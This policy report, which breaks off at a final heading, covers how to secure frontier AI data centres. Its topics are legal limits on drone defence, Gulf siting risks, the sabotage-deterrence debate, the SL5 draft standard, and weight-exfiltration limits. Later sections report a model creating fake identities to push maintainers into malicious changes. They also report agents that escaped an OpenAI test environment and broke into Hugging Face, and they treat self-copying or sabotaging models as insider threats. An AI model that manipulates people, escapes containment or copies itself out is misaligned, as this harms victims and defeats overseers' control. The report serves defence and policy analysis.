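Cloud companies protect their sites with guards, fences, cameras and alarms. AP notes that these measures can keep out intruders but not missiles. In most countries, the law also leaves armed air defence to the state.

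A US company that shot down a drone over its own data centre could be committing a federal crime. American law treats a drone as an aircraft and makes it an offence to destroy one, and communications law forbids private jamming. Congress has authorised the defence, energy, justice and homeland security departments to stop drones that threaten certain sites and missions. A December 2025 law extended some of these powers to trained state and local police. The company may generally watch for drones, hang nets and strengthen its roof. Designation as critical infrastructure would not by itself allow its guards to shoot at drones. British law also bars private owners from jamming radio signals or endangering aircraft. Owners in both countries depend entirely on the armed forces for defence against missiles.

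Abroad, that duty falls on the host country. The United States might help, but a 2023 security agreement with Bahrain, for example, commits the two governments only to consult each other about a response to an attack. An attack on an American company's property also does not automatically give the United States a right to use force in self-defence. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice held that an attack on an American-owned ship under another country's flag was not in itself an attack on the United States. A lawyer could argue the same about an American-owned data centre in Abu Dhabi.

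The law of war protects civilian buildings unless they make an effective contribution to military action and destroying them offers a definite military advantage. Iran said that it had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon supported the US military. A site that was running military work could be a lawful target, though the attacker would still have to weigh the harm to civilians. American ownership alone would not make it one. A hospital that shares a data centre with an army therefore faces a risk it may not know about. A provider could reduce this risk by keeping military work in separate buildings, if the enemy could tell the buildings apart and was willing to spare the civilian ones.

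### Which work can go abroad

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that governments should decide which frontier AI assets and workloads can sit in which countries, and under what conditions, rather than whether such infrastructure belongs abroad at all. The August paper only sets out the problem, and Brookings plans to spend the following nine months developing a framework for these decisions. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, funds the project, and Google has a large interest in where data centres may go.

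The paper describes four risks besides the usual commercial ones. Spies or insiders may steal or corrupt what a site holds. The host government may use its own laws to demand data or change how the site operates. It may also gain leverage, because nobody can move a finished data centre during a diplomatic dispute. Finally, the site may be attacked, which no agreement with the host can rule out.

How much these risks matter depends on what a site is used for. Users notice delay, so there is a technical reason to serve them from a nearby data center. Training can take place almost anywhere, and developers take it abroad mainly for electricity, quick permits and foreign investment. But inference sites also hold the model's weights, so serving users from abroad still exposes the weights to theft. Brookings also counts inference used for research as sensitive work, because it helps developers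 make the next model.

These distinctions suggest that a developer could run a model abroad with little extra risk of theft if the model's weights were already public or it was well behind the frontier. The developer should be much more reluctant to send its newest weights, unfinished checkpoints or automated research abroad. The harm from a physical attack depends more on how much of the developer's total capacity is abroad than on the type of work done there. Losing a tenth of its computers to a missile strike would be expensive, but losing half might put a developer behind for good. A government could therefore reasonably let a developer serve local customers from the Gulf, provided the developer could lose every site there and still carry on its main work.

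Current American policy depends mainly on who owns and runs the computers. A rule of July 2026 lets two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, buy advanced American chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. After that they must have become American companies or go back to the US government for an opinion, though the rule does not define what becoming American involves, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). The two countries have leverage over each other, because the UAE holds the buildings and the United States can refuse to supply the next generation of chips. That leverage does not protect the site from attack by a third country.

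Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who opposed building American AI sites in the Gulf even before the war, told EnterpriseAM that data centres are soft targets and that having to protect them weakens the case for building there. The Gulf still offers cheap power and land, while in the United States some grid connections are slow and local opposition to new sites is growing. A developer could reasonably choose the Gulf if delays at home would cost it more than the war risk abroad, but it should include the cost of replacing uninsured buildings, which few developers had to consider before March.

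### Sabotage as a deterrent

Iran attacked Amazon's sites during a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that a state might attack an AI project in peacetime to stop it from succeeding. If one country were close to building an AI system that would let it dominate all the others, its rivals would have reason to act before the system was finished. They would lose their security if the project succeeded, and everyone might suffer if its makers lost control of the system.

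*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a series of possible responses to a state's pursuit of AI dominance. A rival would begin with spying, then covertly sabotage the project, then attack its power or cooling through computer networks, and as a last resort strike the data centres themselves. The paper argues that AI projects are so easy to damage that every government should expect such attacks, and so none should race for dominance. It calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and holds that it already exists. To make it safer, the paper recommends that states tell each other what would provoke a response, build data centres far from cities and eventually agree on inspections.

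The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect, because a nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate. A state that practised MAIM would have to attack first, based on a judgement about what another country's computers were about to produce. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 is a closer parallel, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to respond with, and China and the United States do. The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubted in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that such threats would produce a stable balance.

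A rival would also have to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that satellite images can show buildings and power lines but not improvements in algorithms, so a state might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that if AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly, a rival that waits for clear proof may have no time left, so any threshold for sabotage has to come well before the danger.

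Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never required perfect information. A frontier project employs many people and depends on many suppliers, so a capable intelligence service should learn a good deal about it. Insiders can easily carry secrets out of AI companies, which supports this reply. But an intelligence service could know a project's methods without knowing how close it is to success, which the developers themselves disagree about.

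Peter Wildeford's *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) questioned whether even well-timed sabotage could stop a determined project. The Gulf strikes offer some evidence on both sides. A few drones put sites out of action for over six months, which is more than the critics might have expected, but most of Amazon's customers moved their work elsewhere. A developer with several large sites and a safe copy of its weights could also keep working, though with less computing power. To stop it, a rival would have to hit most of its sites at about the same time, which would look much more like starting a war than sabotage. The strikes are weak evidence of whether a government would take that step, because Iran was already in an open war and hit sites outside American territory.

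### Whether stronger sites calm or provoke a rival

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works only if data centres remain vulnerable. A government that buries them, surrounds them with interceptors and stocks spare parts makes sabotage less likely to succeed. This could discourage an attack, or it could convince a rival that the government is preparing to race for dominance and that little time remains to stop it.

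A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a project will turn out to be dangerous. Stopping a dangerous project is worth 100 to the rival, and attacking costs it 20 in retaliation. The site is unprotected, so an attack has a 70 per cent chance of success. If the rival attacks at once, it can expect to gain

0.3 × 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 1

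If it waits to learn whether the project is dangerous, and attacks only if it is, it can expect

0.3 × (0.7 × 100 − 20) = 15

So the rival waits. Now suppose the owner starts building a bunker that will cut an attack's chance of success to 20 per cent. Waiting is then worth nothing, because an attack on the finished bunker would gain the rival 20 and lose it 20. Attacking at once is still worth 1, so the rival does slightly better to attack before the bunker is finished. Once the bunker is finished, an immediate attack is worth −14, so the rival does not attack.

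In this example, protection makes an attack more likely while it is being built and less likely once it is finished. The margin is small, and if the rival lost 25 from retaliation instead of 20, it would never attack before it knew more. The rival attacks early because it is about to lose the option to wait. An owner can therefore reduce the danger by protecting a site from the day it opens, so that no rival feels pressure to attack before protection is finished. The owner can also give the rival other ways to wait safely, such as inspections that would show whether a project had become dangerous.

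Better staff vetting, stronger security for model weights and defences against cheap drones mainly stop thieves, criminals and small armed groups. They do little to reduce a major power's ability to attack, since it could still use missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves want model weights tightly secured to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors. A deep bunker with its own power station is more protection than is needed to keep out anyone but a state, so a rival could reasonably ask what the owner plans to do inside it.

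Leaving sites open to attack has a serious drawback, because a site that China could disable at will is also open to Iran, and perhaps to much weaker groups if Gladstone is even partly right about the cost of an attack. The risk that protection will provoke a major power is real but almost entirely theoretical, while the strikes on Amazon and the attacks on substations have already happened. The case for spare transformers, separate power lines, backups in other regions and protection from small drones is therefore much stronger than the case against them. Whether to build bunkers depends on how close rivals think the owner is to an AI system that they would not tolerate.

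## Defences, and how far developers have got

Developers rely on the armed forces to stop missiles, but they can do a lot themselves to stop thieves, spies and saboteurs. Large companies usually start from published security standards, which list the precautions an auditor will look for. In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compared several widely used standards with the layout of a data centre in which one company trains frontier models. The standards included NIST's main cybersecurity catalogues, the international standard ISO 27001 and SOC 2, a type of audit that cloud customers often ask to see. The foundation found that these standards work well in ordinary data centres, but that their designers did not have AI training in mind.

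### What ordinary standards miss

An ordinary data centre concentrates its defences at the boundary, where firewalls inspect the messages that enter and leave. In a training cluster, most traffic stays inside the boundary because the accelerators constantly exchange partial results. If each of 100,000 accelerators has a 400-gigabit-per-second link, together they can send 40 petabits a second, and a device that inspects one terabit a second could cover only 1/40,000 of that. Much of the accelerator network also has nowhere to attach such a device, so an intruder who has got past the boundary has a better chance of moving between machines unseen.

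Existing standards also require a company to identify its sensitive data and protect it accordingly. They don't define weights, checkpoints or training runs as sensitive, so a company could pass an audit while treating its checkpoints as routine backups. There is also no agreed vocabulary for incidents such as tampering with a checkpoint, which makes it harder to compare cases or rehearse a response.

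Security staff also have to distinguish attacks from many accidental faults. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in AI data centres fails every day and sometimes every hour. Some chips return wrong answers without any error message, a fault called silent data corruption. A saboteur could hide small errors among these faults, and investigating every one would take up nearly all of a security team's time.

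For now, developers either treat a training site like any other data centre or improvise controls that outsiders can't easily compare. The foundation recommends starting from NIST's strictest general list of security controls and adding rules for AI. Under those rules, developers would, for example, guard checkpoint storage as closely as their most privileged systems and prepare a plan for responding to stolen weights. Guo and Tomlinson agreed in July that there are no established standards for AI data centres yet, and their own draft only lays the groundwork for one.

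### The SL5 draft and the attacker it assumes

Thiergart and her colleagues on the SL5 Task Force have gone furthest towards filling the gap. Version 0.1 of their standard, dated March 2026, takes NIST's general catalogue and adds stricter requirements for frontier AI. It assumes an attacker from RAND's highest class, OC5, with about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. They mainly have in mind a developer close to automating its own research, because a rival state would then have the most to gain from theft or sabotage.

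The task force wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The task force thanks Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief, among others, but notes that being named does not imply endorsement. Neither company appears to have promised to adopt the draft.

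### Isolated networks and capped connections

The outermost digital layer is an air gap, which means that the network where a developer trains and internally uses its most sensitive models has no connection to the internet or any other outside system. This blocks every attack that needs a live connection, including remote break-ins like the one that reached OpenAI's code repository in July. It doesn't block an infected file that someone carries in. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably crossed an air gap on a portable drive.

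Without the connection, researchers could not install libraries from the web or use online tools in their daily work, and every outside dataset would have to be screened in a separate staging area. The developer also could not serve the public from this network. Thiergart and her colleagues expect the best models to be more valuable for internal research than for serving customers. If they are wrong, a developer will want to sell its best model, and the copy that serves customers will need some other protection.

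RAND published a design for such copies in August 2026. It divides an inference site into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would also prove mathematically that the most important components behave as specified. In 2025 Thiergart asked whether a developer could run models for users at SL5 at all. RAND concludes that it can with existing technology, but only with fixed software, few connections and very limited physical access. It recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, so they would not suit a popular chatbot.

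The draft standard puts the weights in weight enclaves within the air-gapped network. Each enclave occupies a single building and contains only the systems that need the weights, such as those for training and running the model. It runs only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, so an intruder who takes over a researcher's account elsewhere on the network can't run their own programs there. But researchers who are used to seeing the result of a code change in seconds would have to wait for testing and approval. To limit the delay, AI-designed experiments would run outside the enclaves, on confined machines with looser rules.

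Hardware also caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave, so that even an undetected thief would take too long to copy the weights. The draft sets no figure for the cap, which is difficult to choose because the models' useful work has to leave through the same connection. Suppose an enclave holds a 2-terabyte model that a thief could compress 14 times, to 143 gigabytes. Brown and colleagues compressed a very small model about that far before it lost much ability. Suppose also that 1,000 copies of the model work in the enclave as automated researchers, each writing 50 tokens a second at about four bytes a token.

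| What the cap lets out | Outbound rate | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the 1,000 copies write | 200 kilobytes a second | 8 days |
| One token in 20 | 10 kilobytes a second | 165 days |
| 226 tokens a second in total | 0.9 kilobytes a second | 5 years |

To make the theft take at least five years, the developer would have to limit outbound traffic to less than the full output of five copies. These times assume that the thief uses the whole allowance, which would leave none for real work and be easy to notice. A thief who used a tenth of it would need ten times as long.

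Thiergart and her colleagues suggest several ways to send less data out of the enclave. The developer could delete the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave, or keep data-intensive systems inside the enclave. It could also let the model send out only the outline of an experiment and have a weaker model outside run it. This last option would slow theft the most, but the weaker model might do the work badly.

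### Sealed buildings and pairs of staff

The draft takes its building rules from ICD 705, the US standard for rooms where intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, soundproof barrier, normally without windows. Everyone enters through a small chamber with interlocking doors, so nobody can follow a colleague in. Shielding stops the faint radio signals that all electronics give off. The racks that process the most sensitive models need their own shielding of 100 decibels, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion.

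These measures mainly protect against eavesdroppers outside the walls. An employee could still smuggle in a recorder like the one at OpenAI, so the draft also bans microphones, cameras and wireless devices from the secure zone, which would rule out mobile phones and video calls there. Most of these measures would be hard to add to a finished building, because every pipe, cable and air duct has to pass through the barrier without leaving a gap.

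Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels, based on how much access it gives to the models and the systems that protect them. Everyone fills in a private version of the long questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances. Staff at the two highest levels also have interviews, and so do their references. The developer repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. It monitors the most trusted employees most closely.

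Nobody may work alone in the secure zone, and operations on the weights need the approval of two people, at least one of them from the highest level. This is a strong defence against a single spy or a stolen account, but a weaker one against an intelligence service that has placed two people. If a developer paired 100 custodians at random for each shift and two of them were spies, the two would work together about once in 99 shifts, and one shift together might be enough. NIST suggests rotating partners to make collusion harder. Rotation stops two honest colleagues from gradually becoming accomplices, but it also ensures that two spies will eventually be paired.

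The rule would make repairs slow. An outside technician would need an escort from the highest level at all times. If a machine failed every hour and each repair took half an hour, two custodians would spend a combined 24 working hours a day escorting technicians.

### How confidential computing works, and what chips lack

Developers can fairly easily encrypt weights stored on a disk or sent over a cable. But a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, and in an ordinary server the main processor and its operating system can read the accelerator's memory. Anyone who controls the server, including a cloud company's administrator, may therefore be able to copy the weights. Confidential computing is meant to let a developer use a machine without trusting whoever runs it.

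The manufacturer puts a secret key into each accelerator at the factory. When the chip starts up, it takes a fingerprint of its own low-level software and signs it with that key. The developer checks the signature remotely, a step called attestation. If the chip is genuine and its software unaltered, the developer sends it the encrypted weights and the means to decrypt them. The chip then blocks the host's access to the relevant memory until it has decrypted the weights, done the calculation and encrypted the results.

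The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security priorities, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth. Chips with some confidential computing features are already on sale, but Thiergart and colleagues describe three important gaps.

Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area of the main processor to isolate memory and check code, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights. The draft instead calls for the accelerator itself to control access to its memory. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. A state with someone inside the building might open a machine and probe it, so the draft asks for chips that detect tampering and perhaps erase their secrets.

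The remaining gap is that a chip can leak data even if it checks that each small program it runs has a valid signature, because a hostile host could run individually harmless programs in an order that copies the weights. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, has the chip's firmware check the whole sequence of tasks. A developer could instead combine many small programs into a few large ones and verify that none of them leaks data. This would not require the chip maker's help, but it would make the software harder to write and change.

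Isolation cannot prevent a leak through an approved program. If an insider gets a malicious program signed, the chip will run it. If the model's normal answers carry stolen data, the chip will encrypt them and send them on, so the draft also needs the cap on outbound traffic. Guo and Tomlinson mention another weakness of accelerators in general. If a chip doesn't clear its memory properly after a job, the next customer may be able to read the previous customer's data.

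A developer can't solve the hardware problems by spending more on this year's chips. Designers have to include these features before they finalise a chip, and a new generation takes years to develop. A developer that wants suitable accelerators in 2029 therefore needs to negotiate with suppliers now. Thiergart and her colleagues don't know whether such chips will be ready in time.

### What the drafters cannot yet answer

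The draft lists three main open questions, any of which could change its design. They concern staff vetting, hostile data and connections between sites.

A private company can interview references and search public records, but it can't consult an intelligence service's files on a foreign recruiter. Thiergart and her colleagues call private vetting inherently limited and doubt that it is enough against a state. The government might help developers through classified contracts, shared information or a new law. But in 2025 Thiergart thought US clearances were too slow for the industry, and that separating knowledge as strictly as secret government programmes usually do would reduce its productivity too much. Privacy law may also restrict how developers monitor staff in California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters.

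The draft requires a developer to screen all outside data for poisoning and other attacks on models, but says the best available methods don't work against a sophisticated attacker. People would review whatever the automatic filters flag. If the filters flagged 1 per cent of a 100-trillion-token training set, reviewers would have about 750 billion words to read, which would take one person 25,000 years of full-time work at 250 words a minute. The draft sensibly allows them to read a sample, which can show whether a filter works but will probably miss most of the attacks the filter lets through. The developer could therefore train a poisoned model even if the rest of the air-gapped design worked perfectly.

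The connections between sites matter because a developer may not find enough electricity in one place for a frontier training run. Microsoft already links data centres with dedicated fibre so that they can train a model together. The draft would let sites exchange modest amounts of data through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic. But it isn't clear that even this would protect a long-distance link from a leading state. Any data above an enclave's outbound limit would have to travel on encrypted drives.

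That would rule out current methods for training across several cities. If the sites had to combine their results after each of 100,000 training steps and a courier came once a day, the run would take 274 years. Researchers would need a method that let each site work alone for a day or more between exchanges. The draft says this might be possible with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, but calls the idea speculative. Until someone makes it work, a developer has to choose between this level of protection and spreading its largest runs over several sites.

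### What developers say they do

Developers publish little that would let an outsider place them on RAND's scale. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that the most advanced might have some SL4 measures, and that a few were far behind. She stressed that this was her own judgement, and the estimate is now about 18 months old. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts her task force, says current best practice does not reach SL5 and probably won't before AI research becomes automated.

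In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its most capable models. They include two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on outbound traffic, which are milder forms of two SL5 measures. Anthropic aimed the controls at criminals and other attackers outside government, and did not claim that they would stop the most capable states.

OpenAI tightened its rules sharply in August 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that links a model's abilities to the precautions it needs, has a "Critical" level for cyber abilities. This level covers models that can, with little or no human help, find unknown flaws in well-secured systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on them. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, which was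 still in development.

The new requirements included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger encryption of weights and more monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet these requirements. It also stopped some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen the systems used for it, and held back some larger runs for longer. OpenAI says it restarted the largest run on 28 August, under new safety and security requirements.

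Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development for safety reasons. Halting expensive machines is better evidence of a developer's intentions than only publishing a policy. SiliconANGLE reports that the new monitoring uses computing equal to about 20 per cent of the inference capacity it watches. OpenAI wants it to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour by a model. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out malice or pause the activity.

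Monitoring that takes an hour to raise an alert protects weights well only if the developer also limits the outbound rate. At a gigabit a second, a thief could send out the 143-gigabyte compressed model in 19 minutes, before the first alert, whereas at a megabit a second only 0.45 gigabytes would leave in the hour.

OpenAI applied the requirements and judged for itself when it had met them. In August it was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. There are good reasons to update a policy that dates largely from 2023, but outsiders will find it harder to hold the company to rules it is revising.

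### What anyone has verified

OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test Astra before release. Those tests measure how dangerous the model's cyber abilities are, not how well OpenAI protects the weights. A model could pass every test while a foreign intelligence service copied it from a badly guarded server.

The best public evidence about the companies' actual security comes from the break-ins by Hacktron and Cathedral. These break-ins count against any claim that OpenAI or Anthropic is secure throughout, but they don't show how well either company protects its model weights. Hacktron broke in before the August changes, so it tested OpenAI's older controls.

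In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private online group had been using Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation. Anthropic had released the model only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. The group reportedly got in through an outside supplier's systems. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond that supplier. People who can send questions to a model do not have its weights, and the company can cut them off. But the case suggests that a developer can lose control of who uses a dangerous model even when the weights are secure.

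In a convincing test, a hired team with the attacker's skills would have months to try to remove a dummy file as large as the real weights. An independent body would publish the result without details that could help an attacker. The SL5 draft already calls for regular exfiltration tests, though the developer would conduct them. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked specifications for top-level security testing second for cost-effectiveness among all priorities. Three of the paper's authors work for a company that sells such tests, but the need is clear regardless, because nobody outside a developer can currently confirm that the developer has reached SL3.

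A separate RAND study of how government could promote AI security says that competitive pressure and inconsistent approaches raise doubts about voluntary commitments. Self-assessment would continue under the draft standard, which lets a company's own chief security officer certify its secure buildings but lists as an open question whether that gives real assurance. An officer whose employer is racing to finish a model would be under pressure to approve the building.

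### AI as an attacker's tool

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results from a test of AI hacking. It built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

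The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result therefore shows that a model can link many steps of an intrusion, but not that it could do so against a company that was watching. Models have since improved. An OpenAI vice-president said in September that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*.

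Models can also put pressure on people. The UK institute said Mythos had created fake online identities to push volunteers into approving malicious changes to an open-source project, according to a news article on US congressman Ted Lieu's website. AI developers depend on many such projects, as the attacks on LiteLLM and TanStack showed. Having several reviewers gives a project little protection if one attacker can pose as all of them.

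These abilities make RAND's scale less reliable, because it grades attackers partly by the number of people they have. If a model does the work of 90 people, a criminal gang of ten may have the technical skill that RAND expected only from a state. A developer could then have every SL3 measure in place and no longer be safe from the attackers SL3 is meant to stop. A model doesn't give the gang a planted employee, legal cover or the power to tap cables, so protection should weaken most against remote attacks and least against bribery and physical entry.

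### AI as a defender's tool

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. According to Kimball (2026), in *New AI Model Shows How a Data Center Moratorium Puts Every American*, Anthropic claims that Mythos found thousands of severe flaws in major software and operating systems, and the company started a programme called Glasswing with Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, the Linux Foundation and others. This is a second-hand account from an advocacy group that wants more data centres, and the claim about the flaws comes from the model's developer. Firmer evidence comes from Mozilla, which said in April that a new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found.

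A defender can fix many flaws and still leave enough for an attacker to find. Suppose a system has 100 serious flaws, and an attacker's model has a 50 per cent chance of finding each one. Suppose too that the defender has already searched with an equally good model and fixed what it found. If the two searches are independent, the attacker will still find 25 flaws on average. To bring that average below one, the defender would have to fix at least 99 of the 100.

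However, two copies of the same model would tend to notice the same flaws. A company that searches its software with a new model some months before attackers get anything as good can therefore fix many of the flaws they would have found. The advantage of early access disappears if an attacker gets the stronger model first.

A fix also protects only those who have installed it, and attackers can study a published fix to discover the flaw behind it. Guo and Tomlinson say the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first confirmed use has fallen sharply since 2018, though they give the fall as "more than 1,000" without a unit. AI data centres are badly placed to respond quickly, because an operator may have to interrupt a training run to update its machines, and a faulty update could stop all of them. AI will probably help defenders most with software that updates itself, such as a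 browser, and least with firmware in a cluster that operators are reluctant to switch off.

Frontier developers have an advantage over other defenders because they can use a new model on their own systems before anyone outside has it. But giving a model wide access to code and networks to find flaws also puts a very capable system in a position to attack from the inside. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had first escaped from an OpenAI test environment. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since deactivated an unreleased model that played a key part in the attack. On an air-gapped network, those agents would have had no route to another company, though they could still have attacked OpenAI's own machines.

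The SL5 draft treats a model that might sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems as a distinct kind of insider threat. Many of the measures that stop spies should also hinder such a model, but this version has none designed specifically for it. Thiergart said in 2025 that no system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, and that strong containment would only give people time to find better solutions.

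## Why developers underinvest, and what public money can buy

A developer can have sound commercial reasons to turn down a security measure that would be well worth its price to the country. The developer pays for the whole measure, but much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. Economists call this kind of harm an external cost. If thieves used a stolen model to attack hospitals, for example, the hospitals and their patients would bear most of the damage. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on model weights, gives another example in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal the think tank IFP published in August 2025. In his example, a foreign power plants a backdoor in an American model for use in a future war, and the developer's profits don't suffer until the war starts.

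### The gap between private and public benefit

A company that cares only about its profits will buy a security measure if

Δp × L > C

where Δp is the fall in the probability of a breach, L is what a breach would cost the company and C is the price of the measure. The country as a whole gains if

Δp × (L + E) > C

where E is the external cost.

Suppose a measure costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of a serious theft by 10 percentage points. A theft would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else $45 billion. The measure is therefore worth $5 billion to the country as a whole but only $0.5 billion to the developer, which won't buy it.

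These figures are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of E, but the decision doesn't require a precise one. C divided by Δp is $20 billion, so the developer would buy the measure if a theft would cost it more than that. The country should want the measure if the total loss would be more than $20 billion, which, with L at $5 billion, means E only has to be more than $15 billion.

The same formula explains why developers buy plenty of security without help. If a $10 million login system cuts the chance of the theft by one percentage point, it is worth $50 million to the developer. Developers are likely to underinvest most in the expensive measures at SL4 and SL5, which matter mainly against attacks by states.

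Competition makes security more expensive for each developer. Suppose the $2 billion measure also delays a developer's next model by a month, and the delay loses it $1 billion of profit to an American rival. The measure now costs the developer $3 billion, but most of the extra $1 billion is not a loss to the country, because the rival gains it. Nevo argues that a developer that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage unless the other market leaders do the same. If all American developers accepted the same delay, none would lose customers to another, though they might all lose some to developers abroad.

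### Developers' own reasons to protect their models

One reply is that a developer already has enough reason to guard a frontier model, because the model is among the most valuable things it owns. Investors value the largest developers at hundreds of billions of dollars. If a theft did lasting damage to such a company, it could cost more than $20 billion, and the company would then have reason to pay for the measure in the example without public money. Developers sometimes make expensive choices for security, as OpenAI did in August when it halted some of its training.

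This reply works best for theft by criminals. If a gang published the weights, anyone could run the developer's product without paying, and the developer would lose sales at once. An intelligence service would probably keep the model to itself. The developer would then lose few customers, might never learn of the theft and would probably have a better model on sale within months. Yet a hostile state could do great harm with the stolen model, so developers may have the weakest commercial motive to stop some of the most dangerous thieves.

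Their public commitments fit this pattern. Anthropic did not claim that the controls it announced in May 2025 would stop the most capable states. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He also found that OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. OpenAI has since gone further with its requirements for Astra. These commitments are ambiguous evidence, however, because nobody has yet built a frontier system at SL5, so a company might want that protection and be unable to buy it.

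Developers' spending on the research that would make SL5 possible is a better test. IAPS finds that important technologies for defence against states remain underfunded. Part of the reason may be that a developer can't keep the benefits of such research to itself. If it pays for the design of a more tamper-resistant chip, the manufacturer will also sell the chip to other developers. Suppose ten developers would each gain $100 million from a research project that costs $500 million. Their combined gain would be twice the cost, but none of them would pay for the project alone. They could share the bill, but each would do better to let the others pay and buy the chip later.

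### What the proposals would pay for

Several proposals would use public money to fill these gaps, and Nevo's is the most detailed. In *After Mythos*, a memo for IAPS, Rosen and Covino ask for a small trial site and more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) estimates the cost of better defences for AI data centres nationwide.

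| Proposal | Who would receive or spend the money | Sum | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevo: research and small pilot sites | Research agencies and companies they fund; the defence or energy department for the pilots | Not given | Two to three years for the wider programme |
| Nevo: full-scale SL5 sites | The defence or energy department, with private partners | Tens of billions of dollars | After successful pilots |
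| IAPS: research on hardware and supply chains | Military research managers, small companies and prize winners | Not given | Not given |
| Rosen and Covino: secure inference pilot | Government agencies working with industry | Not given | Not given |
| Rosen and Covino: larger budget for CAISI | CAISI | At least $84 million a year | Every year |
| American Security Project: cyber and physical defences | AI data centres | $2 billion | By 2030 |

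Nevo wants the United States to develop the tools for SL5 now, so that it can use them quickly if AI becomes critical to national security. Military researchers would look for ways to replace insecure parts of a program without changing what it does. They would also make mathematical proofs of software security usable by companies without specialists. The government would release some of the anti-tamper technology it has kept to itself, and might stockpile critical components, as it does oil.

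The pilot sites would run finished models but not train new ones. They would serve government customers and provide an emergency place to secure a model found to be dangerous only after training. RAND's August design shows what such a site might look like, and RAND recommends starting detailed design and prototyping now. RAND paid for the study from its own income and charitable donations, so this part of the groundwork cost the government nothing.

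The largest omission from these proposals is the cost of the security itself. Nevo's tens of billions would buy full-scale sites, presumably including the computers, so the figure doesn't show how much SL5 would add to the price of a site someone was going to build anyway. Rosen and Covino want their pilot to test both feasibility and cost, and learning about these is a good reason to build a small site before committing to a large one.

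IAPS would start by having DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, create posts for two programme managers, one for AI hardware security and one for physical supply chains. These managers usually stay for a few years and choose which outside teams to fund. One priority would be research on side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out secrets such as encryption keys from a chip's power use or the signals it gives off. Independent researchers find these attacks hard to study on AI chips because manufacturers keep the designs secret, so a grant could be more useful if it came with access to the designs.

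The American Security Project's figure of $2 billion is poorly supported. *Securing the Stack* doesn't say who should pay, and the source it cites is a property adviser's guide to the price of building a data centre. The sum is also tiny compared with what the industry spends. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. That is almost $2 billion a day. If better protection added 1 per cent to the cost of what they build, these four companies alone would need more than $7 billion a year. The $2 billion might pay for fences, spare parts and better monitoring at many sites, but is unlikely to pay for protection against the most capable states.

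### Grants, purchases, shared sites, land and tax relief

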